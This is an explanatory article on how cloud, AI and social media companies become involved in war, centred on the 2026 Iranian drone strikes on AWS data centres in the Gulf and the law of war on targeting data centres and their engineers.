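# Commercial cloud, AI and social media companies in wartime

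## How a commercial service becomes part of a war

On Sunday 1 March 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The same day, unidentified "objects" hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, Kalia and Soni reported for Reuters. The building belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A day later, AWS acknowledged that drones had struck two of its sites in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Three large banks reported outages, and Careem, an app for hailing cars and ordering food, went down, according to Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026).

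UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found no public information on whether the three buildings were doing any work for an army (*Clouds of war*, 2026).

Cloud companies, AI developers and social media platforms offer much the same service to everyone, including, in a war, the armies, their suppliers and the people under fire. Armies have long bought from private firms, and their enemies have long bombed those firms' factories. Unlike with a lorry or a shell, the seller never hands over a digital service. The service runs on machines the seller controls, under the seller's rules, for as long as the customer uses it. The operator, meaning the company that runs the cloud, network, platform or AI model, therefore remains involved once fighting begins.

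### Four ways in

A military can use a commercial service as a tool by renting storage, computing power or access to an AI model for its own work, such as payroll or choosing targets. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all supplied the Israeli military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on AWS and did not disclose whether the March strikes had affected its operations.

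An enemy can treat an operator's premises as a target, as happened in the Gulf. This can happen even if the operator has not picked a side, and even if the enemy is wrong about what goes on inside the building.

Because the operator keeps control of the service, it can also become a gatekeeper that decides who stays connected. Sometimes a company cuts a user off on its own judgement, usually under its usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with the service), and sometimes a government orders it to do so through sanctions. The best-known example of a gatekeeper is SpaceX, which controls access to its Starlink satellite internet at the front in Ukraine. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of Claude raised the same question of company control for an AI model.

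Social media companies mostly become part of a war by carrying wartime posts to people inside and outside it, even when no army is their customer. They influence what people see through the design of their ranking systems, software that predicts how users will react to posts and orders their feeds accordingly. They also decide on takedowns, the removal of posts, accounts or pages.

A single company can hold several of these positions in the same week, and one tends to lead to another. When an army moves its work onto a commercial service, its enemy gains a reason to attack the buildings that house the service, and the operator gains leverage over the army that no lorry maker ever had over a customer.

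### Who shares the building

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network instead of owning them. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US standards institute offers to federal agencies, describes a service in which customers get capacity when they need it, without dealing with anyone at the provider. The provider shares its machines among many customers, reassigns them as demand changes, and measures what each customer uses.

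How much the provider can see depends on what the customer rents. With bare infrastructure, the customer installs its own operating system and programs, and the provider looks after the hardware. With finished software, such as web-based email, the provider runs nearly everything. An infrastructure provider can therefore know exactly how much computing an army uses but have little idea what it is for. With AI models, the model's maker and the cloud host may also be different firms, each with its own usage policy, as with Claude on AWS.

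The cloud runs in large buildings called data centres. AWS groups its data centres into regions, each a separate geographic area, and divides every region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, designed so that a failure in one zone does not spread to the others. Zones in the same region are up to about 100 km apart, according to *Availability Zones*, a page of AWS's technical documentation.

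That distance is a compromise. Zones that are far apart are less likely to fail together, but many customers want synchronous replication, in which a system does not count a record as saved until a second zone has saved it. Every write then has to wait for a round trip between the zones. Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip between zones 100 km apart takes at least one millisecond. A bank's software can handle that delay, but a round trip from the Gulf to Germany takes tens of milliseconds.

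AWS keeps its zones apart to guard against failures of power, water and fibre, and against earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but it does not list war among these hazards. A fire or flood usually hits one place and leaves the other zones running, but an enemy can choose to strike several places at once. In March the Emirates region lost two of its three zones, according to Christian. Copies in a distant region would have survived, but customers have to arrange those themselves, and some may be unable to because data residency laws require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country.

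Inside the data centres, several customers' accounts may run on one physical server by default, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. A customer can reserve hardware for itself, but it does not control where that hardware stands or who rents the rack beside it. According to Mell and Grance, cloud customers generally do not know the exact location of their resources and can at best specify a country, a state or a data centre. A bank in Abu Dhabi knows that it uses the Emirates region, but it does not know which server holds its accounts and has no ordinary way of finding out whether an air force is renting the one next to it.

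It is harder to say how often military and civilian customers share a building. UNIDIR states flatly that the same data centres carry both military and civilian workloads, meaning the programs or data that customers keep on someone else's servers. But some clouds are closed to the public. Mell and Grance also describe private clouds, which serve one organisation, and community clouds, which serve a group with common security needs. When the Department of the Navy announced new American cloud orders in June 2026, it listed "private infrastructures and dedicated connections" among the benefits. Secret American workloads are probably kept well away from civilian ones. Mixing is more likely for less sensitive work and for armies with smaller budgets, and outsiders, including the enemy's targeting staff, will often be unable to tell whether a building is shared.

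### Why the machines stand so close

One reason companies don't keep their servers far from any likely war is delay. A request to an AI model travels to a data centre and waits for a free chip before the answer comes back as text. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025) puts the typical round trip between a user and a cloud data centre at 50 to 150 milliseconds, and at more than 200 between continents. Hardly anyone would notice this delay on a single question, but a program that queries a model fifty times in a row, waiting for each answer before sending the next request, would spend ten seconds in transit at 200 milliseconds a round trip.

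Running the model near the user cuts that time, though not reliably. In three days of measurements for *WANSpec* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest median delay before it began to answer when it ran in the AWS region the request came from. But at some hours the queue for chips was so long that the model answered sooner from a region on another continent. Distance is one of several sources of delay, and a minor one for long answers.

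Training a model, the long computation that produces it, depends far less on location, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Brookings also names sovereign wealth, cheap energy and permissive siting rules as reasons the Gulf has attracted data centres. Christian counts one cloud data centre in the Middle East in 2018 and 18 new cloud regions by March 2026.

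### Why armies rent

A rich military can build its own clouds, as the American one has, but in December 2022 the Pentagon still awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract to commercial vendors. Its chief information officer, John Sherman, said the department would keep its existing clouds. He argued that none of them both worked at all three classification levels (unclassified, secret and top secret) and reached from the continental United States to what the military calls the tactical edge, which might be a ship or a small coral atoll. Lopez (2022) reported his remarks for the department's news service in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*.

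The Pentagon awarded a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion jointly to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It had started over after accusations of politicisation and a long court fight ended an earlier contract (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

JWCC by itself commits the Pentagon to very little. It sets the terms on which military organisations can place task orders directly with any of the four companies, at commercial prices or better. By July 2025 those orders came to roughly $1.7 billion, under a fifth of the ceiling, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Expands JWCC Next to Include Nontraditional Cloud and AI Vendors* (2025). Officials quoted in AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) said there were more than 200 orders by June 2026, which took an average of 45 working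 days each to award. They said most of the work was at the two security levels that the Pentagon uses for its more sensitive unclassified data and for secret data.

The buyers' reasons are mostly ordinary commercial ones. The Navy gave orders to all four companies in June 2026 and expected volume discounts, competition on price, a wider choice of services and less dependence on any single network. UNIDIR makes the stronger claim that only commercial providers can now manage the quantities of data that modern sensors and military AI involve. That is difficult to check from outside. Sherman made the milder claim that the department's own clouds lacked the breadth and depth of JWCC. The Pentagon's spending plans also suggest that it needs commercial providers. In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, asked large American cloud companies to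 bid for a successor contract worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. According to Edwards (2026) in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, the contract's objectives include AI, data analytics and service that keeps working where connections are poor or an enemy blocks them.

The Pentagon is paying for the use of commercial data centres with commercial defences. According to UNIDIR, the largest operators have strong cybersecurity and good plans for natural disasters, but their data centres were not designed to withstand military attack. Many are the size of a small city, and they are difficult to hide and extremely expensive to protect against missiles and drones.

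### Civilians, not combatants

International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, uses "combatant" only for people, broadly the members of the armed forces of a belligerent (a state or armed group that is a party to the conflict). A company in this position is therefore not a combatant in law, though calling it one as a figure of speech does little harm. Combatants in a war between states may lawfully fight. Their enemies may attack them at almost any time, and a state that captures them may not prosecute them merely for having fought. Civilians are protected from attack, and a civilian who joins in the fighting can be tried for it.

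Horowitz (2024), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains in *The Business of Battle* that technology workers are civilians unless they belong to the armed forces or an organised armed group. As civilians, they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Company property, from offices to fibre-optic cables, is also civilian unless it meets the legal test for a military objective.

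These rules apply to a particular building or engineer at a particular time, so nobody has to decide whether a company such as Amazon has joined a war. If an army's use turns one data centre into a lawful target, the company's sales office across the city and the people in it remain protected. An engineer who travels with troops to keep a system running remains a civilian, even though the Third Geneva Convention gives authorised contractors of this kind prisoner-of-war status if the enemy captures them. UNIDIR thinks such deployments may become common.

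The company's choices still affect how exposed everyone is. In Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War*, Horowitz advises operators that serve both armies and civilians to separate the two uses where feasible, and to tell civilian customers as openly as possible what harm they might face. Both are hard to do in a public cloud, where by default customers share servers without knowing who else uses them.

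Sanctions law and corporate human rights standards apply alongside international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL binds the warring parties and individuals caught up in the fighting, including company staff, and governs whom and what an enemy may attack and with what care. Sanctions law binds companies directly, forbidding them to deal with listed people, firms or governments or to supply certain services to a country. Corporate human rights standards, chiefly the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, are not binding in themselves, but they call on companies to identify and address harm their business contributes to, with closer checks, known as heightened due diligence, where there is a war.

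## When a data centre or an engineer may lawfully be attacked

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets the rule for attacking buildings and equipment. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the treaty, but its definition of a military objective binds them too, because states accept it as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, examined the definition in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026).

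An enemy may attack an object only if the object makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a "definite military advantage" at the time of the attack. Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object, even if the attacker would gain from its loss in other ways. People often call a building that serves both civilians and an army a dual-use object, but Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, point out that international law does not recognise the term. In law, the building is either a military objective or a civilian object.

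### Contribution

Article 52(2) lists four ways an object can contribute to military action: its nature, location, use and purpose. A tank contributes by its nature, wherever it is parked. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, write in *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026) that a commercial data centre almost never contributes by its nature. They add that its location is also unlikely to matter unless it stands somewhere like a military base.

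That leaves use, meaning what the object does now, and purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. A data centre contributes to military action through its use if, for example, an army stores intelligence there or runs its command network on the servers. The army's share of the building makes no difference at this stage. Schmitt's example is a power station that supplies a command post. It contributes to military action even if almost all its electricity goes to civilians.

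Lawyers disagree about how closely an object's use must relate to the fighting for it to be a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) requires a close connection, as when the object supplies electricity to a military headquarters. Its *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) adds that use by armed forces does not by itself turn civilian infrastructure into a military objective. Schmitt sets a looser standard, under which an object that supports military operations can qualify without any direct tie to combat. An army's payroll system probably contributes too little to qualify under the ICRC's standard, but a commander could at least argue that it qualifies under Schmitt's.

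On either reading, a contract between an army and a cloud company is not enough to make a data centre or an engineer a lawful target. It shows that the army has bought a service, but not which building provides it or whether the work has anything to do with the fighting.

A contract may still be evidence of purpose. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use, and he does not count the mere capacity for such use. Alcala and Nasu are more permissive. They think a contract for the military use of equipment can be a sufficient sign of what the enemy intends, and that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. Their view of contracts is reasonable when a contract reserves a particular hall for an air force. Their argument about powerful computers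 is hard to reconcile with Schmitt's exclusion of mere capacity and would cover almost any large AI data centre, though they warn against presuming that such places are targets.

### Advantage and doubt

The advantage must be concrete and military. According to both the ICRC and Schmitt, weakening the enemy's economy, frightening its population or pushing its government towards negotiations does not count. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, however, reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. Schmitt rejects this because it would make the word "military" meaningless.

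Attackers must also judge the military advantage at the time of the attack. A building that an army stops using becomes civilian again, unless there is good reason to expect the army to use it again. This matters more for a data centre than for a warehouse, because an operator can move an army's work to other machines without any sign visible from outside. Intelligence that is a month old may therefore identify racks that only civilian customers now use.

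If attackers doubt whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action, Article 52(3) obliges them to presume that it is not. France applies this presumption to computer systems. It rejects the less strict rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber warfare by an international group of experts. That rule lets attackers in doubt decide the question after a careful assessment. Germany also wants a careful assessment, but it applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain. *Military objectives*, part of a legal reference site run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, collects these positions.

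The United States used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption, partly out of concern that one would increase the danger to civilians. Since the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, commanders must presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. They still do not have to remove all doubt before attacking. That could decide whether a data centre may be attacked, since a satellite photograph shows its cooling units and car park but not who its customers are.

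### One building at a time

Article 52 covers objects, so no company, industry or network can be a military objective as such. Ukraine's attacks on Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, led to a dispute over this point in the summer of 2026.

On the night of 17 July, Ukrainian drones hit Wildberries warehouses at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and at Kotovsk in the Tambov region, killing eight employees and injuring more than 70. By late August, Ukraine had struck more than twenty of the company's warehouses and at least seven more people had died, according to Davit Khachatryan's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Articles of War, 2026).

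President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. Schmitt, writing after only two strikes, thought that this would satisfy the contribution condition if true, but that a warehouse full of electronics that a soldier might one day order would remain civilian. He also stressed that evidence about one warehouse does not show whether another may be attacked.

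Khachatryan concluded from the whole campaign that Ukraine appeared to have chosen the company itself as its target. Zelensky had called the strikes "long-range sanctions", and by late July he was reportedly defending them by saying that Wildberries enabled the sale of tactical military items. Ukrainian analysts close to the effort said the aim was to damage the Russian economy and, through it, the state budget. In August Ukraine's military intelligence said that its cyber specialists had disrupted the retailer's customer service and payments, which are unrelated to drone parts. According to Khachatryan, Ukraine never alleged that the Russian state was buying supplies through these warehouses, only that outside sellers listed militarily useful goods on the site. Governments can sanction a company for its activities as a whole, but they may not choose buildings to bomb on that basis.

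Ukraine's best defence would be to point to a pattern of verified cases, which Khachatryan accepts can support an inference about another warehouse. Wildberries has roughly 200 major sites, though, so the inference would need a great deal of evidence, all of it current at the time of each strike. Ukraine may also hold unpublished intelligence on individual warehouses. Khachatryan's criticism is therefore strongest against the reasons Ukraine has given in public, and it does not establish that any particular strike was unlawful.

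The same reasoning applies to the separate buildings of a data centre campus. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot in which only some tanks hold military fuel. The attacker may treat those tanks as targets, whether or not the depot is called one "facility". Costa Rica goes further for cyber operations and assesses each computer, cable or router that can be separated from the network.

### A hall of 1,000 racks

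A hypothetical case illustrates the remaining disagreements. A data centre has 1,000 server racks in one hall of a single-hall building. An air force uses 40 of them to run the software it uses to select targets. The other 960 serve a bank, a hospital and several hundred small firms. The air force keeps copies of its data at two other sites.

The 40 racks clearly contribute to military action, and it does not matter that they make up only 4 per cent of the hall. It is much less clear that destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. If either of the other sites can take over within a minute, bombing the hall would interrupt the air force's service for no more than a minute. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues conclude in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (2025), a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, that this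 kind of redundancy can make a definite advantage hard to establish. Without a definite advantage, the company's property remains civilian. Alcala and Nasu reach a similar result for satellite images that an army stores in several places. Attacking the hall would then be unlawful regardless of the harm to the bank or the hospital.

Copies do not always have this effect. If another site holds the data but has no spare computers to process it, losing 40 racks still slows the targeting. The attacker may also intend to destroy all three sites. W. Casey Biggerstaff, another law teacher at the US Military Academy, writes in Articles of War's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) that an advantage can build up incrementally, provided that the expectation is reasonable and not speculative. If the attacker has an even chance of destroying each of the two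 remaining sites, the first strike gives a one-in-four chance of shutting the system down. No rule settles whether that chance is enough to make the advantage "definite". The chance is lower if the other sites are in countries outside the war, where a strike would also have to satisfy the UN Charter's limits on the use of force.

The lawfulness of an attack also depends on the information reasonably available to the commander, so copies of the data that no one outside the air force could discover give the hall little protection.

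### What counts as civilian harm

Suppose instead that there are no copies and the hall is a military objective. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (the rule of proportionality). Under all the main views, civilian harm includes casualties among the technicians on the night shift and foreseeable casualties further away, such as patients who die because their hospital loses its records. The views differ on how to treat damage to the 960 civilian racks and the building around them.

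When the enemy uses part of a data centre, the dominant view is that the entire physical structure can qualify as a military objective, as the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). The United States concludes that damage to the building does not weigh against the attack, because proportionality protects civilian objects and no part of the building is one. Schmitt set out this position and its rivals in Articles of War's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021). Israel's armed forces take the same legal view of the structure, but they count civilian objects inside it, such as furniture. Israeli officers told Schmitt that, as a matter of policy, they also try to spare the parts of a building that the enemy is not using. Denmark also normally leaves out damage to the civilian part of a building, but orders its forces to count it when that part is of "particular and direct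 importance" to protected people.

Israel's exception for furniture might matter a great deal in a data centre. A server rack is more like furniture than a wall, since workers bolt it down and replace it every few years. If civilian racks count in the way desks do, Israel's position comes close to the ICRC's for data centres, where the contents are worth more than the structure. Israel does not appear to have addressed whether racks count as furniture.

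The ICRC accepts that the whole building is a military objective, but it wants the attacker to weigh both the damage to the civilian part and the loss of its civilian use. Otherwise a minor military use would exclude the rest of the building from the calculation, however important that part was. In the invented hall, military use of 40 racks would exclude the other 960. In support, the ICRC cites a judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which treated the Old Bridge at Mostar as a military objective. The trial chamber took into account that the bridge's destruction in 1993 cut off a Muslim enclave from food and medicine.

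Schmitt objects that the treaty text mentions only damage to civilian objects, and the ICRC itself agrees that this building is not one. He also considers the Mostar case a poor precedent, because the whole bridge served a military purpose and the judges were counting the suffering of people who depended on it. Finally, he argues that counting the civilian share could encourage armies to move into large, busy buildings.

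Schmitt seems to be right on the wording of the treaty. But the ICRC's concern is serious for clouds, where an army's data can end up beside a bank's without any intention to hide it. The choice between the two views also affects how most of the likely harm from a strike on a data centre is counted. Patients' deaths count under every view. But if the bank closes for a month and a hundred small firms lose their customers, very little of that harm may count under the American approach, because Schmitt does not regard loss of use as damage in its own right. The ICRC does count loss of functionality.

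Schmitt prefers a third reading, though he said in 2021 that as far as he knew, no state had adopted it. If the attacker can find and hit only the part of a building in military use, only that part is a military objective and the rest remains civilian. Otherwise, the whole building is a military objective. Israel described its 2021 strike on the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, which housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, in those terms, saying it was impossible to take down only the floors Hamas was using.

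Moffet and Travers argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even when the military use is real, because a bomb could hardly single out 40 racks used by the military in a hall where every rack depends on the same power and cooling. Their argument works if each group of servers is a separate object. If the building is one object, as most states and lawyers think, the bomb strikes a military objective, and the civilian harm becomes a question of proportionality. The passage they rely on in the *Tallinn Manual* concerns a cyberattack, where the attacker could have chosen a more precise means, but it does suggest a limit on bombing. An attacker must choose the feasible means that does least harm to civilians, so one that could disable the 40 racks through the network, with the same military result, would struggle to justify destroying the building.

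SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, says data centres should never be lawful targets. The treaty text contains no such exemption, though it bans reprisals against civilian objects.

### Are the bank's records an object?

The records stored in a data centre may matter more to people than anything else in it, but states disagree on whether they are an "object" under the law of war. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts said they are not, because an object is something visible and tangible. Israel, Denmark and Chile agree, and Israel argues that the law of war has always understood objects to be tangible things.

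Germany, Finland, Norway, Romania, Costa Rica and Austria extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data. France protects what it calls content data, such as bank and medical records. Costa Rica argues that the law protected tax and social security records when governments kept them on paper. The ICRC finds it hard to reconcile the deletion of essential civilian data with the purpose of the rules.

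The question matters most when the attacker wipes the disks and leaves the building standing. On the Israeli view, deleting the bank's records is not in itself damage to an object, so the targeting rules apply only if the attacker should expect physical harm as a result. Germany treats harmful effects on stored information as enough to make an operation an attack, so the usual rules apply in full. The Israeli reading follows the ordinary meaning of the 1977 text, but it gives a bank's records less protection than its physical property.

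Treating data as an object can also open it to attack. Germany says that a stock of data can become a military target even if civilians use it too. Copies reduce the civilian harm from an attack, just as they reduce the military advantage. If the bank also keeps its accounts in another country, the attacker has less civilian loss to weigh, whether or not it regards data as an object.

### Objects that pay for the war

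If the 40 racks instead had no targeting software and processed payments for the country's oil exports, which help to fund the army, the United States might consider them a military objective. It counts contributions to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as contributions to military action. Most states and commentators, including Schmitt, reject this reading. They consider the link between government income and military action too remote, since almost any productive business helps to sustain a war. The military advantage of attacking the racks is also uncertain, because it depends on markets and on how the government adjusts its budget.

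The American position is narrower than its critics often suggest. The United States does not claim that everything that earns money is a target, and a former Pentagon general counsel said that each additional link between an object and military action generally makes the advantage of attacking it less certain. In the best defence of this position, Biggerstaff argues that an attacker can sometimes trace the money, and that a blanket exclusion would give exports a special protection that states never wrote into the law.

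Biggerstaff tests the idea on Ukraine's strikes against Russian oil. Ukraine hit the Moscow refinery twice in June 2026, and Ukraine's UN representative said the plant made fuel for tanks and combat aircraft. If so, the refinery is a military objective because of its use, and the war-sustaining argument is unnecessary. Export ports such as Ust-Luga and Primorsk are harder cases. The head of Ukraine's security service has said oil extraction and refining provide around 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget. Biggerstaff thinks such dependence makes a traceable link more likely, but he finds the lawfulness of strikes aimed purely at revenue too close to judge from public information.

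Heavy dependence means that Russia would be poorer without the ports, but not that a particular cargo paid for a particular missile, and a government that loses one source of income can borrow or cut other spending. The same difficulty applies to the payment racks, which are one step further removed because they only move the money that the oil earns.

### The engineers

Technicians in a data centre remain civilians even if the building is a lawful target. An attack that kills some of them can still be lawful, but the attacker must count them in the expected civilian harm and may not aim at them unless they take a direct part in hostilities.

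No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. After several years of expert meetings, the ICRC published guidance in 2009 with three conditions, and an act must meet all of them. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected against direct attack (the threshold of harm). The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part (direct causation). The act must also be designed to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another (the belligerent nexus). The guidance does not bind states, and Greipl and colleagues acknowledge that states and experts still disagree about parts of it.

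An engineer who replaces failed disks in a data centre, including some in the air force's racks, helps to keep the targeting software running, but any harm to the enemy comes much later and through other people's decisions. Her work therefore fails the causation condition for direct participation in hostilities, as does work in an ammunition factory. The *Tallinn Manual* experts also agreed that general maintenance of computer equipment is not direct participation, even if someone later uses the equipment in the fighting. The answer might change if a unit called her in during a strike to restore the only system guiding it.

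Her colleague adjusts the targeting software during an operation. Pilots report that it is misidentifying lorries as missile launchers, and he changes its settings so that the next wave finds the launchers. This is likely to harm the enemy, it forms an integral part of a specific operation, and he does it to help one side. He therefore meets all three conditions, and the enemy may attack him while he does it. If he spent the same afternoon improving the software for general release, with no particular operation in mind, he would probably remain protected. Greipl and colleagues draw a comparable line for staff who produce and sell cyber weapons, whom they compare to arms manufacturers.

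Critics think the ICRC made the conditions too narrow. Schmitt objected in 2010 to its treatment of people who assemble roadside bombs in a workshop. The guidance classes this work as indirect participation, even though the bombs may go straight to the fighters who plant them. The ICRC answers that an unbroken chain of cause and effect cannot be enough, because that test would also make targets of arms workers and a large part of any country's workforce. Nils Melzer, who led the ICRC project, defended the guidance against Schmitt and three other critics.

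The other main dispute is over how long the engineer loses his protection. On the ICRC's reading, an engineer who adjusts the software loses it during each act and regains it when he goes home. Critics call this a revolving door and say it leaves him better off than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack in his sleep. Austria sides with them on cyber operations, holding that a civilian who carries out a series of operations is a lawful target from the first one until the whole period ends, including the gaps. The ICRC replies that the revolving door is deliberate, because a civilian who is not taking part at that moment poses no military threat. A practical danger of the Austrian rule is that it would let an enemy strike software engineers at home, among their families and neighbours.

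Some staff cannot know whether their work counts as direct participation in hostilities. A security engineer who blocks an intruder at a power company may be stopping an ordinary criminal or an enemy military unit. Greipl and colleagues therefore doubt whether such work always has the necessary link to the conflict, although defending a military network may well count as direct participation. In cases of doubt, attackers must presume that a civilian is not taking part, so an enemy who cannot establish which of two engineers is adjusting the targeting software may not attack either.

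## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

Iran's attack on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf was probably the first time a state deliberately bombed data centres from the air, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The lawyers who examined it agree on most of the law, but they don't know whether any army was using the buildings, which would settle the legal question.

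### From March to October

The first hit came at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, according to an Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* reports that firefighters cut power to the building and its backup generators while they fought the fire. A second Emirati site also went down.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a dated copy of Amazon's status log, records the first errors in Bahrain at 05:56 UTC the next morning, 2 March. Amazon attributed them to a "localized power issue" and at first expected repairs to take hours. More than 18 hours later, it named drones as the cause in both countries.

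Sources still disagree about whether a drone hit the Bahrain site directly. Amazon wrote that a drone struck "in close proximity" to the building, while Kahn's article counts all three sites as struck. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately. Amazon is better placed to know where the drone landed, and only Iran knows where it was aiming. Amazon and Fars may both be right if the drone was aimed at the data centre and missed, but it could also have hit something else that Iran was attacking.

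The threats soon spread to other companies. According to The Intercept, on 11 March Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, published a list of dozens of sites in the region that it called enemy technology infrastructure, including Microsoft and Google data centres. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the part of Iran's armed forces that had claimed the Amazon strikes, declared 18 American technology companies legitimate targets and told their employees to evacuate.

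Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). A second availability zone failed, which took the whole cloud region offline. A strike also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah.

A memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June collapsed within days. On 11 October, Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported a new threat from Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to carry out such attacks if intense fighting resumed. Officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf, which would also delay repairs. Iran has said it could target seven major cables under the Strait of Hormuz,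 according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

### Why two zones were enough

Amazon's Emirates region has three availability zones, and on 1 March it lost two of them. Many databases keep a copy of each record in each zone and accept a change once two of the three copies have confirmed it. Anyone who then reads two copies will find the latest version, because at least one of the two must have confirmed the change.

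If one zone is destroyed, the copies in the other two still form a majority and work continues. If two are lost, the remaining copy may be intact, but it cannot detect whether the others are destroyed or merely cut off and still accepting changes. Continuing alone could leave a bank with two different balances for the same account, so the system stops. Adding copies in the same three zones would not help, because surviving the loss of any two would require every zone to hold a majority of the copies, and only one can.

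Amazon designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally when the first zone lost power. Errors climbed once the second zone was also affected, according to webhosting.today (2026). DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, had problems too, and many other services depend on these two. About 60 services went down, 404 Media reported.

Capacity was also a problem. If customers had spread their work evenly across the three zones, losing one would raise the load on each of the other two by half, and losing two would triple the load on the last. Amazon restricted the launch of new virtual servers in the Emirates for similar reasons, and said it would relax the limits as recovery and capacity allowed.

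Engineers restored part of the service by changing the software. On 3 March customers could again store and retrieve new files, according to the copy of Amazon's notices in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. Full access to files from before the strikes depended on repairing the damaged buildings.

The Bahrain region also kept running after it lost one of its three zones in March, which gave customers about a month to leave. When a second zone failed in April, Amazon said the damage exceeded what its services across several zones "are designed to withstand".

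### Banks, taxis and lost data

Outages hit Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing app Careem. Abuwasel (2026) adds in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that many affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and had not known that their work ran through the region.

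On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Some accounts make the loss sound smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, for instance, describes data held at two facilities, but Amazon's notice covers an entire region and one zone in another.

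Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones in September, including one that had been running normally in early March. It promised news on the Emirates "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027.

Amazon said most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. It did not say how many had not. The organisations most likely to have been harmed are those that data residency laws prevented from storing a copy abroad, and Abuwasel points out that moving data across the border in an emergency could also have broken those laws. Amazon advised customers to move to its regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Its only other region in the Middle East is in Israel, a party to the war.

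### Who might have been using the buildings

In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska found no public report that the United States or any other party to the war had stored data or run AI at the three sites hit in March.

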